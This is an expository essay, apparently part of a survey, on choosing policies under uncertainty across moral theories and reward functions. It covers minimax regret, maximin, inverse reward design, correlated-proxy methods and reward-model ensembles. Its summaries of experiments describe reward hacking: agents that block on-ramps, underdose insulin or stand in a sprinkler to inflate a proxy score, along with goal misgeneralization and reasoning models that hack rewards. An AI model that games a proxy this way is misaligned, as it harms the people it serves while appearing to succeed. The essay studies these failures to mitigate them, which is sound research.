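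Dynamic programming, the usual quick way to plan, works backwards one step at a time. It fails here because it would let the adversary pick a new objective at every step. Suppose a policy gives up 5 points of welfare in its first decision and 5 points of rights in its second. Its regret is 5 under either theory, but an adversary who can switch theories between the decisions makes it 10. Rigter and colleagues give a step-by-step method and show that it is exact when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. Moral theories don't meet this condition, because the same theory is correct at every step. Their method for such cases lets the adversary switch only every *n* steps, and a larger *n* gives a better answer but takes longer to compute.

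Exact solutions are practical only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) cites the result that the general problem is intractable, and proposes saving time by first finding the policies that are best for at least one possible objective. Regan and Boutilier instead let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which gave an average error well under 10% in their tests.

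### Asking the questions that matter

Regan and Boutilier wanted to spare people from specifying every reward. Instead, people answer yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the reward's current bounds, so each answer halves its range. One way to choose the next question is to pick the reward with the widest range. The other choice is also based on how often the current policy or its strongest competing policy would collect each reward, so it excludes rewards that neither would collect.

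They tested both ways of choosing questions, with minimax regret and with maximin, on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions. A simulated user answered truthfully from a hidden reward function. With minimax regret and the second way, the policy was close to the best one for the hidden rewards after fewer than 50 questions, or less than one per reward. The program could prove its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy. The maximin policies had much higher true regret. After the early questions, they also had lower worst-case scores, the measure that maximin optimizes, because maximin had led the program to ask less useful questions.

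A second test, with 90 states and 900 rewards, involved sharing computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The program's questions had covered 12% of the rewards, while the maximin version's covered 68%.

The idea of asking only questions that could change the decision carries over to moral theories, but these numbers probably won't, because nobody has a hidden table of correct moral values to answer from. If we leave lotteries aside, limited rollout has the smallest maximum regret whenever the rights theory scores full rollout below −5. An ethics panel would have to agree only that the score is below −5, and could still disagree about whether it should be −40 or −400. For an averager with the original credences, the choice changes at −43, so the panel would need to be much more exact. All this questioning happens before the system acts, unlike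 asking a mentor along the way.

### Regret as a training method

More recent work uses regret against goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

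Maximising average reward does little to prevent this. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes and the maximum reward per maze is 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce such a mouse. An adversary trying to maximise regret would pick exactly the mazes where the mouse misses the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the smallest possible is also within 0.01 of the best average reward, for any later mix of the mazes that the adversary could have chosen.

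The experiments used three grid games. In the corner game, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, while every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest of these methods, which could edit mazes and calculated the best possible reward exactly, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

The weaker versions estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had earned in that maze. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent seldom did well by luck, so the estimate was too low. One regret-based method did worse there than ordinary training. Moral theories would raise the same difficulty, because a system that can't find the best policy for a theory will underestimate how much it is giving up under that theory.

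Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a maximin adversary, which picks the mazes with the lowest reward. It soon collected mazes where the mouse earned nothing, and the mouse failed to learn even easy mazes. Some mazes have walls all round the cheese, so the mouse earns nothing whatever it does. Maximin selects these mazes for their low reward, but they give no basis for choosing between policies, just as a theory that condemns everything gives no basis for choosing between actions.

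The adversary in these experiments varies the situation, while the true reward function stays fixed and known. The results are therefore good evidence that minimising regret can train an agent to pursue an objective its designers have already chosen, but only indirect evidence about choosing between moral theories.

### Judging a choice in retrospect

Kolker and colleagues plan across moral theories, and their method sounds a lot like regret. It adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection. A person imagines each way a decision could turn out and asks whether the decision would still seem defensible, given what was known at the time.

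The planner builds an argument for each policy from each of its possible outcomes. Under a given theory, an argument for one policy attacks an argument for another if its outcome was better and its policy could have been expected to do better. Because of the second condition, a policy isn't penalised for bad luck. For example, a company that funds drug research with an even chance of saving lives is not at fault if the research fails, but it would be at fault if it made beauty products instead. Each policy's "non-acceptability" is the number of attacks on its arguments, weighted by the probability of the outcomes, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest total.

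The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying, and Carla would have a 10% chance. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's. When the two rank equally, the planner has Hal steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against theft raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but Hal still steals. In another run, the rule allows theft with compensation, and Carla's welfare ranks below both the rule and Hal's welfare. The non-acceptability is then 0.147, and Hal steals but leaves as much money as he can. If Carla's welfare ranks first, he waits at home.

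As with regret, a theory produces an attack on an option only if an alternative would have done better by that theory's own standard. But the planner counts the attacks, regardless of their size, instead of looking at the largest. If each option in the hospital example has one certain outcome and the theories rank equally, full rollout receives two attacks, both from the rights theory, while limited rollout receives three and waiting receives four. The planner would therefore choose full rollout, even if the rights theory scored it at −40 million.

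### Options that nobody chooses

The standard objection to minimax regret is that its choice can depend on an option that nobody would take. Suppose someone proposes compulsory treatment for everyone, which scores 50 for welfare, 8 for priority to the worst off and −1,000 for patients' rights. The regrets become:

| Theory | Full rollout | Limited rollout | Wait | Compulsory treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
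| Welfare | 40 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| Priority to the worst off | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Patients' rights | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Maximum regret | 40 | 45 | 50 | 1,000 |

Compulsory treatment is by far the worst option, but adding it moves the system from limited rollout to full rollout, even when lotteries are allowed. The choices under averaging and maximin stay the same. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same contrast with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, under which the ranking of two options never depends on whether a third is available.

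This makes the rule easy to manipulate. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best under some scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it win. A company that wants to sell full rollout, which is the best option for welfare, would only have to get compulsory treatment onto the list of options.

Regret is measured against the best score under each theory, so adding an option that is never strictly the best under any of them leaves the regret of the other options unchanged, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out. Defenders can also say that the list of options ought to matter because it shows what is at stake. If 50 points of welfare really are available, limited rollout gives up more than we thought. This reply is fair when somebody might reasonably take the new option, but it is hard to accept when the extra welfare comes only from treating everyone by force.

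Any other way of combining regrets either has the same problem or gives up what makes the rule distinctive. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any continuous rule that never prefers larger regrets and ignores irrelevant options amounts to averaging with a fixed set of probabilities. Designers could instead strike out unacceptable options before calculating regrets, but someone has to decide which options are unacceptable. A designer who strikes out compulsory treatment because it violates patients' rights has already sided with one theory over another.

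## Which objectives belong in the set

Designers take a moral side when they choose which theories to include, before they apply any decision rule. Suppose the hospital's designers never think of patients' rights. The candidate set then contains only welfare and priority to the worst off, under which full rollout scores 10 and 8. Averaging, maximin, BROIL and minimax regret all choose full rollout. Maximin also guarantees a score of at least 8 under the listed theories, but full rollout scores −40 if the rights theory is correct.

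Putting every possible objective in the set doesn't help. Suppose the designers, afraid of missing something, add the reverse of each theory, which gives every option the opposite score. No policy can then have a lowest score above 0, because whatever it gains under a theory it loses under that theory's reverse. Waiting has a lowest score of 0, so no policy can beat it under maximin. Even the scheme with an opt-out, which scored 4, 3 and 0, now has a lowest score of −4. Limited rollout still minimizes maximum regret, but that maximum rises from 5 to 39. Someone who averages across theories can give the reversed ones almost no credence and choose much as before, so the boundary of the set matters most to people who hoped to avoid using credences.

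A useful set has to exclude some objectives, and someone has to justify excluding them. Researchers have studied this problem in a simpler setting, where a designer has written down one reward function and the agent must infer what else the designer might have meant. Their tests use grid worlds, simulators and chatbots, and none includes moral theories as candidates.

### A written objective as evidence

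An engineer programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She is thinking of places without lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should treat her function as a proxy objective, which is evidence about what she wanted in the places she considered. A function that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in those places, so her choice is no evidence against that function.

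To draw inferences from a proxy, the robot needs a model of how designers choose one. Each candidate objective is a list of weights *w* on features of the situation. Let φ(w̃) be the feature totals that the robot expects to collect in the training environment if it follows the proxy w̃. Then w·φ(w̃) measures how good that behaviour is by the standard *w*, and the model is

P(designer writes w̃, if she wants w) = exp(β·w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

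The number β stands for the designer's skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best one. The normalising constant Z(w) is the total of exp(β·w·φ(w′)) over every proxy w′ she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of each candidate:

P(w, given w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

In an invented hospital case, a triage system gives equal probability to two candidates, one that counts only welfare and one that also subtracts a point for each overridden refusal. The designers could have written either of two proxies. In their simulator, the first leads to 10 points of welfare and 4 overridden refusals, and the second to 8 points and none. If the designers want only welfare, the proxies are worth 10 and 8 to them, and with β = 1 they write the first with probability 0.88. If they also care about refusals, the proxies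 are worth 6 and 8, and they write the first with probability 0.12. Given the first proxy, the system therefore lowers its probability that the designers care about refusals from 0.5 to 0.12.

Now suppose nobody in the simulator refuses treatment. Both candidates then score the two proxies the same way, so the probability that refusals matter stays at 0.5. A cautious planner would respect refusals in the real hospital, even though the designers never mentioned them.

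The normalising constant prevents a mistake. Without it, a candidate that added 5 points to every possible outcome would look about 150 times more likely than the same candidate without the bonus. Z(w) cancels the bonus, because it applies to every proxy. But each term in Z(w) requires the robot to work out how it would behave under a different proxy, which is a planning problem in itself, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

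- The robot draws a limited number of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up their terms. Including the candidate itself in the sum improved the results.
- The robot replaces the total over proxies with a total over all the routes it could take in the training environment. The calculation then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the proxy, pretends it has watched β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour, and infers the reward from them.

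The candidate set is a sample of weights that the robot draws from the posterior. The robot fixes a reference point for the scores, then applies maximin to the sample. In a preliminary comparison, it did much better when it searched for the worst weights separately at each step than when it searched once for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a small sample may contain no single set of weights that penalises every dangerous kind of ground. If the candidates were moral theories, searching at each step would let the adversary change theories between steps.

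### The Lavaland tests

The researchers tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot can recognise lava, but its proxy reward function was designed for a place without any.

In a second version, the robot has two sensors that agree on all the training maps. On the test maps, the first reads lava as the target and the second reads it as grass. A robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava if the proxy relies on the first sensor. The training maps give no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors identify.

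The other two versions have no lava detector. The robot instead observes 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depend on the terrain. Alice wants to score the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, she fits a linear reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, she trains a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, then scores the labels.

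Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava and published the results as a bar chart without exact figures. The cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than the literal one. It avoided lava reliably in the two simple versions and did about as well with raw observations, even though it had not been given a concept of lava. Both robots did worse with the classifier, which must give lava one of its existing labels and quite often labels at least one lava cell as a target.

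Those results depend on the candidates including a reward function close to the true one. All the candidates were linear in the features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work if no candidate comes near the truth. For example, if the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no linear function of those three numbers would express what Alice wanted. The inference also requires the robot to solve many planning problems, which is slow in a complicated world. The resulting caution also extends to unfamiliar things that are good.

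Another weakness is that the model of designer error assumes mistakes are random, not systematic. Suppose patients in the simulator do refuse treatment, but the designers ignore this because they have never taken refusals seriously. The system then treats their neglect as a considered choice, and its probability that refusals matter falls to 0.12.

The system can make a similar error if it is wrong about what the designers could have written. The forum post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* discusses cases in which the robot's model of a person includes the best choice, but the actual person doesn't have that option. If the designers' software had no field for refusals, the designers could not have penalised refusals, and a system that believed they could would draw the wrong conclusion from the proxy.

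One remedy is to keep asking a person for feedback after the system has left the training environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) groups the environments a robot encounters into batches. For each batch, the program selects a few reward functions whose comparison should be most informative, and a person chooses the one that works best in each environment. The robot updates its posterior after every answer and carries it into the next batch.

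Liampas tested this on a 12 × 12 grid. When each query covered a single environment, the robot came close to the best policy after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward function. With batches of ten environments, one query was enough, though it needed ten separate answers. When Liampas asked for one answer to cover a whole batch, the robot never settled on a reward function, because a function could work best in one environment and worst in another. An ethics panel would probably have the same trouble if it had to name the best theory for all cases at once.

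In another test, each new batch introduced features absent from earlier ones, and the robot still reached the best policy after about 40 answers. This is encouraging, but the answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, and the robot's list of weights included the "new" features from the start. The robot learned how much they mattered, which is easier than discovering a consideration that nobody had listed.

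### Bounding the set by correlation

A second approach drops the list of features and selects candidate rewards by how closely they track the proxy in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. As long as people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a system trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps with its own cars, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the drivers behind those cars are stuck.

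Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy relative to a reference policy, such as normal human driving. The proxy and the true reward must have a positive correlation *r* across the situations that this policy visits. They call it reward hacking when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Their remedy, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy but penalises visits to situations that are rare under the reference policy. Divide a policy's visitation frequencies by their total, so that they become shares of time μ(s, a). The penalty is a multiple of the square root of

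χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1,

which is zero for the reference policy and grows quickly when a policy does rare things often. If the reference policy takes some action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it 10% of the time, χ² is about 0.8. If the reference policy takes it only 0.1% of the time, χ² is about 9.8.

Training for language models usually penalises changes in the probability of each action instead. These small changes can add up. In a simulator of diabetes care where the proxy reward puts heavy weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time and leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The reference policy's true score was −72,600, and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599,000. Training with ORPO raised the score to −47,600, while the usual penalty on actions gave −73,400, slightly worse than the reference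 policy. Both penalties were set to their best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward.

Staying close to a reference policy is not always safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes reasoning models in which more conservative training led to more reward hacking later, when the models kept learning and received unfamiliar inputs.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) turn the idea into a maximin problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their candidate set contains every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. They rescale each candidate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, so the reference policy scores 0 under every candidate. This rescaling doesn't change which policy is best.

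This set is infinite, but the adversary's best choice has an exact formula. Let P(s, a) be the rescaled proxy, A the new policy's average proxy reward, and L(s, a) the policy's share of time on a pair divided by the reference policy's share. The worst candidate is

R\*(s, a) = r·P(s, a) − k·[L(s, a) − 1 − A·P(s, a)],

where k is a positive constant that makes the standard deviation 1. The first term keeps the required correlation with the proxy. The second penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, except where the proxy itself explains the change. Under this candidate the policy scores

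r·A − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − A²),

and the agent looks for the policy that makes this number as large as possible.

Suppose the reference policy is what the hospital's doctors do now, which includes overriding a refusal in one step out of 1,000, and the proxy counts only welfare. A new policy raises average welfare by half a standard deviation but overrides refusals in 10% of steps. If it changes nothing else, χ² is about 10.1, and with r = 0.953 its worst score is about −0.47. The candidate that gives it this score is a theory on which overriding one refusal cancels out ten standard deviations of welfare. That theory has a correlation of 0.953 with welfare under present practice because overrides are so rare. A policy with the same gain in welfare and no extra overrides has a χ² of 0.25 and a worst score of 0.48. The method therefore protects refusals even if nobody lists patients' rights as a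 candidate. Inverse reward design can do this only if refusals affect some feature on its list.

If the true reward is in the set, the worst score is a guaranteed minimum for the policy's improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations. This guarantee holds only if the new policy stays where the reference policy sometimes goes. A correlation measured under the reference policy doesn't limit rewards in places that policy never goes, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily low.

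Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a lower bound on the same improvement. Algebra shows that both bounds are positive exactly when A is greater than √(1 − r²)·√χ², so the newer formula certifies no additional policies as safe. But it gives the exact worst case, which makes it a better basis for choosing among policies.

The correlation *r* controls how wide the set is. At r = 1, the set contains only the proxy. At r = 0, the highest worst-case score any policy can get is 0, and copying the reference policy achieves it, much as waiting did when the hospital's set included the reverse of every theory.

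### What the simulations found

The formula requires an estimate of the ratio L(s, a), so Liu and colleagues train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. They found that the original ORPO trained this network too little, so ORPO's policies sometimes went to places the reference policy never visited.

They also tried a linear version, in which every candidate reward function is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This makes the set smaller and lets designers see which features the adversary exploits.

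The tests used five tasks. Two were the traffic and glucose simulators. The third was a simulated pandemic, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits political backlash. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. The fifth was a chatbot, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The first four columns of figures show the true reward in each task's own units. The last two show the worst score in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0.

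| Task | Reference | ORPO | Maximin | Linear maximin | Worst, ORPO | Worst, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | not tested | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not tested | −1.8 | −0.1 |

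Maximin beat the reference policy on true reward in all five tasks, and ORPO did so in four. ORPO scored higher than maximin on true reward in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot, but its designers had tuned it with knowledge of the true reward. Maximin had a better worst-case score than ORPO in every task, by a very large margin in traffic and the pandemic. The margin was small in tomatoes, where a version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator beat maximin with a score of −1.1. The worst-case scores exclude runs that reached states the reference policy never visits, where the adversary could lower the reward without limit.

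All the worst scores in the table are negative. The reference policy's worst score is 0, so by the maximin standard, copying it would have been better than using any of the trained policies. The training evidently didn't find the formula's true maximum, probably because the ratio L(s, a) is hard to estimate. The policies were useful in practice, but the guarantee doesn't explain why, since it never ruled out a loss.

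The linear version did guarantee a positive score against every allowed combination of the proxy's own features, with a worst case of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, including journey times in traffic and political costs in the pandemic, the worst scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Leaving out one feature was enough to turn a guaranteed gain into a possible loss, which is the clearest experimental result here on the effect of an incomplete candidate set.

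The choice of *r* also made a large difference. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Maximin beat the reference policy only at 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic task, only at 0.7 and above in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and only between 0.2 and 0.6 in the tomato task. No single value beat the reference policy in all four tasks, though Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known.

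Measuring the correlation is better, but requires true scores for a sample of cases. If 100 cases judged under the reference policy show a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. A cautious designer could use the lower end, because for any policy that improves on the proxy, a guarantee for one correlation also holds for every higher one. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the policy that minimizes the largest regret across the possible values of *r*, but they have not yet tested this.

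### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often build the set by training several reward models and treating each as a candidate. Hahami and colleagues trace three ways of combining the models' scores to a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the lowest score, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

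Ideally, different reward models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models for each task and model size. They trained five base models that differed only in their random seed, then trained each five times on the same human preferences. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but disagreed about new answers. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different base models scored different answers highest more than half the time.

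Because of that disagreement, ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, especially when each member had its own base model. Taking the lowest score, which is the maximin rule, generally did worse than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

No way of combining scores removed the errors that all members of an ensemble shared. For example, chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts, and summaries became too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, an ensemble raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller increase than with either ORPO or maximin.

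*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of *n* reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. This requires the models' errors to cancel out on average, but the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues describe don't cancel out.

A set of moral theories can have the same fault. If ten ethicists from one department each write a reward function for the hospital, all ten functions may leave out the relatives who care for patients at home, and maximin over those functions would then leave them out too.

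### Drawing the line around moral theories

The technical methods give designers two ways to decide which objectives belong in the set, and each requires something that ethics lacks. Inverse reward design requires a list of features that can express the right answer. A moral theory left out of the set is like a reward that no combination of Lavaland's features can represent, and observing more cases only shifts probability among the theories already in the set.

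The correlation method needs a reference policy under which the right morality is known to correlate with the proxy. Current practice is the obvious choice for a hospital, and it worked in the example above because the doctors already respected almost all refusals. Suppose instead that every step involves a patient who refuses treatment and the doctors override half of these refusals. The theory on which each override cancels ten standard deviations of welfare then has a correlation of only about 0.2 with welfare, so a designer who still assumes 0.953 would leave that theory out of the set.

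The method would then also favour current practice over reform. Current practice overrides half of refusals, so a policy that respects every refusal departs from it as far as one that overrides them all. If neither policy changes average welfare, both have a worst score of about −0.30, and an agent that follows the rule prefers to keep overriding half. A reference policy therefore protects established wrongs along with what people already do right. Designers could instead use an idealised reference policy, such as the conduct of an admired doctor, but people with different moral theories admire different doctors.

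Some kinds of evidence could still support a boundary. The simplest test is to leave out each known theory in turn, find the maximin policy for the rest, and score that policy under the omitted theory. In the hospital example, maximin still waits if the designers drop either welfare or priority to the worst off. If they drop patients' rights, maximin chooses full rollout, which scores −40 under the omitted theory. A set that fails this badly depends heavily on including every relevant theory. Passing would be only mildly reassuring, since an undiscovered theory may be unlike all the known ones.

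Designers can also check the set against judgements from outside it. Agreement inside the set can't reveal an error that all its members share, as Afrin and Shihab proved for panels of judges. They add that one outside check is not enough, because noise in the check can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Two checks with independent errors solve this, and they are most convincing when they work in different ways. For a hospital, these might be an ethics panel's verdicts on particular cases and interviews with patients some months after treatment. If the panel and the patients both keep condemning decisions that are acceptable under every theory in the set, the set is probably missing something.

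Evidence of this kind can also justify excluding a theory. The reverse of the welfare theory holds that it is good to let patients suffer, which contradicts almost every confident moral judgement people make about hospitals. That is a good reason to leave it out because it makes the theory very improbable, but this argument relies on credences, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Maximin still needs a cut-off, and it treats a theory just above the cut-off the same as any other in the set while ignoring one just below it.

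With the original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a hospital using maximin will wait if it includes every theory with at least 5% credence, because the set then contains patients' rights. If it requires 15%, patients' rights is excluded and the hospital will choose full rollout. No cut-off leads it to choose limited rollout. Someone who turned to maximin because nobody can defend a credence of exactly 10% will find it just as hard to defend a cut-off of 5% rather than 15%.

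## What counts as zero, and on whose scale

Even when the list of theories is fixed, maximin's choice can depend on where each theory sets its zero. Suppose the hospital's designers add 5 to every score under the patients' rights theory, so that full rollout scores −35, limited rollout 4 and waiting 5. The order of the options and the gaps between them stay the same under that theory. But each option's lowest score across the three theories is now −35 for full rollout, 4 for limited rollout and 0 for waiting, so maximin switches from waiting to limited rollout.

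Averaging gives the same answer as before, because the extra 5 points raise every option's expected choiceworthiness by 0.5. Minimax regret also gives the same answer, because the best option under the theory gains the same 5 points as the others. BROIL's answer can change, and with λ = 0.1 and the worst 10%, it switches from waiting to limited rollout.

Dividing the rights theory's original scores by 10 gives −4, −0.1 and 0, which again preserves the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps. The maximum regrets become 4 for full rollout, 5 for limited rollout and 10 for waiting, so minimax regret switches to full rollout. Averaging still favors full rollout, but it is also sensitive to the scale. Multiplying the original rights scores by 1.08 would be enough to switch it to limited rollout.

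Maximin still selects waiting if the rights scores are multiplied by any positive number, because waiting scores exactly 0 under every theory, each alternative scores below 0 under one of them, and the multiplication doesn't change any score's sign. Rescaling can change the choice if waiting scores below 0 under some theory. In the earlier variant where waiting loses 3 points of welfare, multiplying the rights scores by 4 changes the maximin choice from limited rollout to waiting, if we leave lotteries aside.

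MacAskill and colleagues name two kinds of comparison between theories. Theories are unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the gap between two options under one theory is, for example, three times the gap between two options under another. They are level-comparable if it makes sense to say that an option scores higher under one theory than some option does under another. Averaging and minimax regret use only gaps, so they need comparable units. Maximin depends on which theory gives the lowest score, so it needs comparable levels. If it can choose lotteries, it also needs comparable units, because it has to weigh a chance of gain under one theory against a chance of loss under another.

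| Rule | Add a constant to one theory's scores | Multiply one theory's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Minimax regret | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Maximin | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| BROIL (λ below 1) | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Nash bargaining | No effect | No effect |

Nash bargaining avoids both problems because it multiplies the theories' gains over a disagreement point. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores leaves its gains unchanged, and multiplying them by a positive constant changes every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking of options stays the same. MacAskill and colleagues leave level comparisons out of their book to keep the task manageable. The book is therefore less useful for applying maximin to moral theories, which requires those comparisons, than for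 averaging across them.

### Reference points for a cautious robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem in Lavaland, where each candidate is a list of weights on features. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and the programmer subtracts the second action's features from both. The second action then scores 0 under every candidate, so a worst-case planner selects it unless the first action is better under all of them. Subtracting the first action's features would favour the first action in the same way. The zero point of a feature encoding is usually an accident of programming, so it shouldn't determine what the robot does.

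The hospital example has the same flaw. Maximin selects waiting if waiting is the zero. If the designers use limited rollout as the zero instead, the lowest scores for full rollout, limited rollout and waiting are −39, 0 and −5, so maximin selects limited rollout. If they use full rollout, the lowest scores are 0, −5 and −10, so it selects full rollout. Maximin selects whichever option is the zero because no alternative beats that option under every theory.

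Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that rewards need a reference point, and compared three:

- The initial state scores 0 under every candidate. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely.
- The robot's average features in training, when it follows the proxy objective, score 0. The robot then tries to match its training behaviour.
- Each candidate's scores drop by a constant that depends on all the possible trajectories, meaning complete routes.

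The constant in the third method is

c(w) = log of the total of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories ξ.

After subtracting c(w), a route's score is the logarithm of the probability that an agent with that reward function would take the route, if the agent favoured better routes but sometimes made mistakes. This roughly controls for how much reward is available under each candidate. It is also close to minimax regret. When the stakes are large, the best route dominates the total, so c(w) is nearly the best available score. If we treat the three hospital options as routes, their lowest scores after the subtraction are about −40.3, −5.0 and −10.0, almost exactly the negatives of their maximum regrets.

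The researchers tried every combination of planning methods on the two simplest versions of Lavaland, and the training reference point worked best. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those it knew even with lava present. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. A triage system trained on ordinary months might have no policy available in an epidemic that resembled its training behaviour.

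### One worst case, or one at every step

A larger difference in the same tests came from how often the planner looked for the worst candidate. It can pick one for the whole route:

max over ξ of [ min over w of Σ w·φ(sₜ) ],

or a new one at each step:

max over ξ of Σ [ min over w of w·φ(sₜ) ].

The second score is never higher than the first. Suppose a triage plan has two steps. The first step scores 4 for welfare and −3 for rights, and the second scores −3 for welfare and 4 for rights. The whole plan totals 1 under each theory, so the first method ranks it above waiting, which scores 0. The second method adds the −3 from each step and ranks the plan below waiting, with a score of −6, even though its total is positive under both theories.

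The step-by-step method was nevertheless much more robust in Lavaland, probably because it can combine penalties from different sampled reward functions. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar kinds of ground, and each sampled function independently has a 50% chance of penalising each kind. A sample of 100 functions will almost certainly include some that penalise any given kind, but has only about a 9% chance of including one that penalises all ten.

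That advantage comes from the sampling, so it doesn't carry over to a short list of moral theories that the designers have written out in full. The scores of the three hospital theories aren't missing anything that taking a new minimum at every step could recover. The extra caution would still rule out plans that cause a loss under a theory and make up for it later.

### What each baseline assumes

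The designers can set zero at the same option for every theory or at a different option for each. This table gives each hospital option's lowest score under six choices of zero, with every theory's units unchanged.

| Zero | Full rollout | Limited rollout | Wait | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −40 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| Limited rollout | −39 | 0 | −5 | Limited rollout |
| Full rollout | 0 | −5 | −10 | Full rollout |
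| Each theory's best option | −40 | −5 | −10 | Limited rollout |
| Each theory's average option | −26.3 | 0 | −5 | Limited rollout |
| Each theory's worst option | 0 | 4 | 0 | Limited rollout |

The fourth row is equivalent to minimax regret. Maximin and minimax regret differ mathematically only in where each reward function's zero is set, though they can look like rival attitudes to risk.

The low-impact proposal sets zero at the status quo, meaning what the designers expect to happen if the agent shuts down. This baseline counts the deaths of patients while the agent waits as no loss, even though under the welfare theory they are as bad as deaths the agent causes. People who see a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it may accept that. Utilitarians generally don't, so choosing this baseline means taking a side in one of the disputes that the method was supposed to handle.

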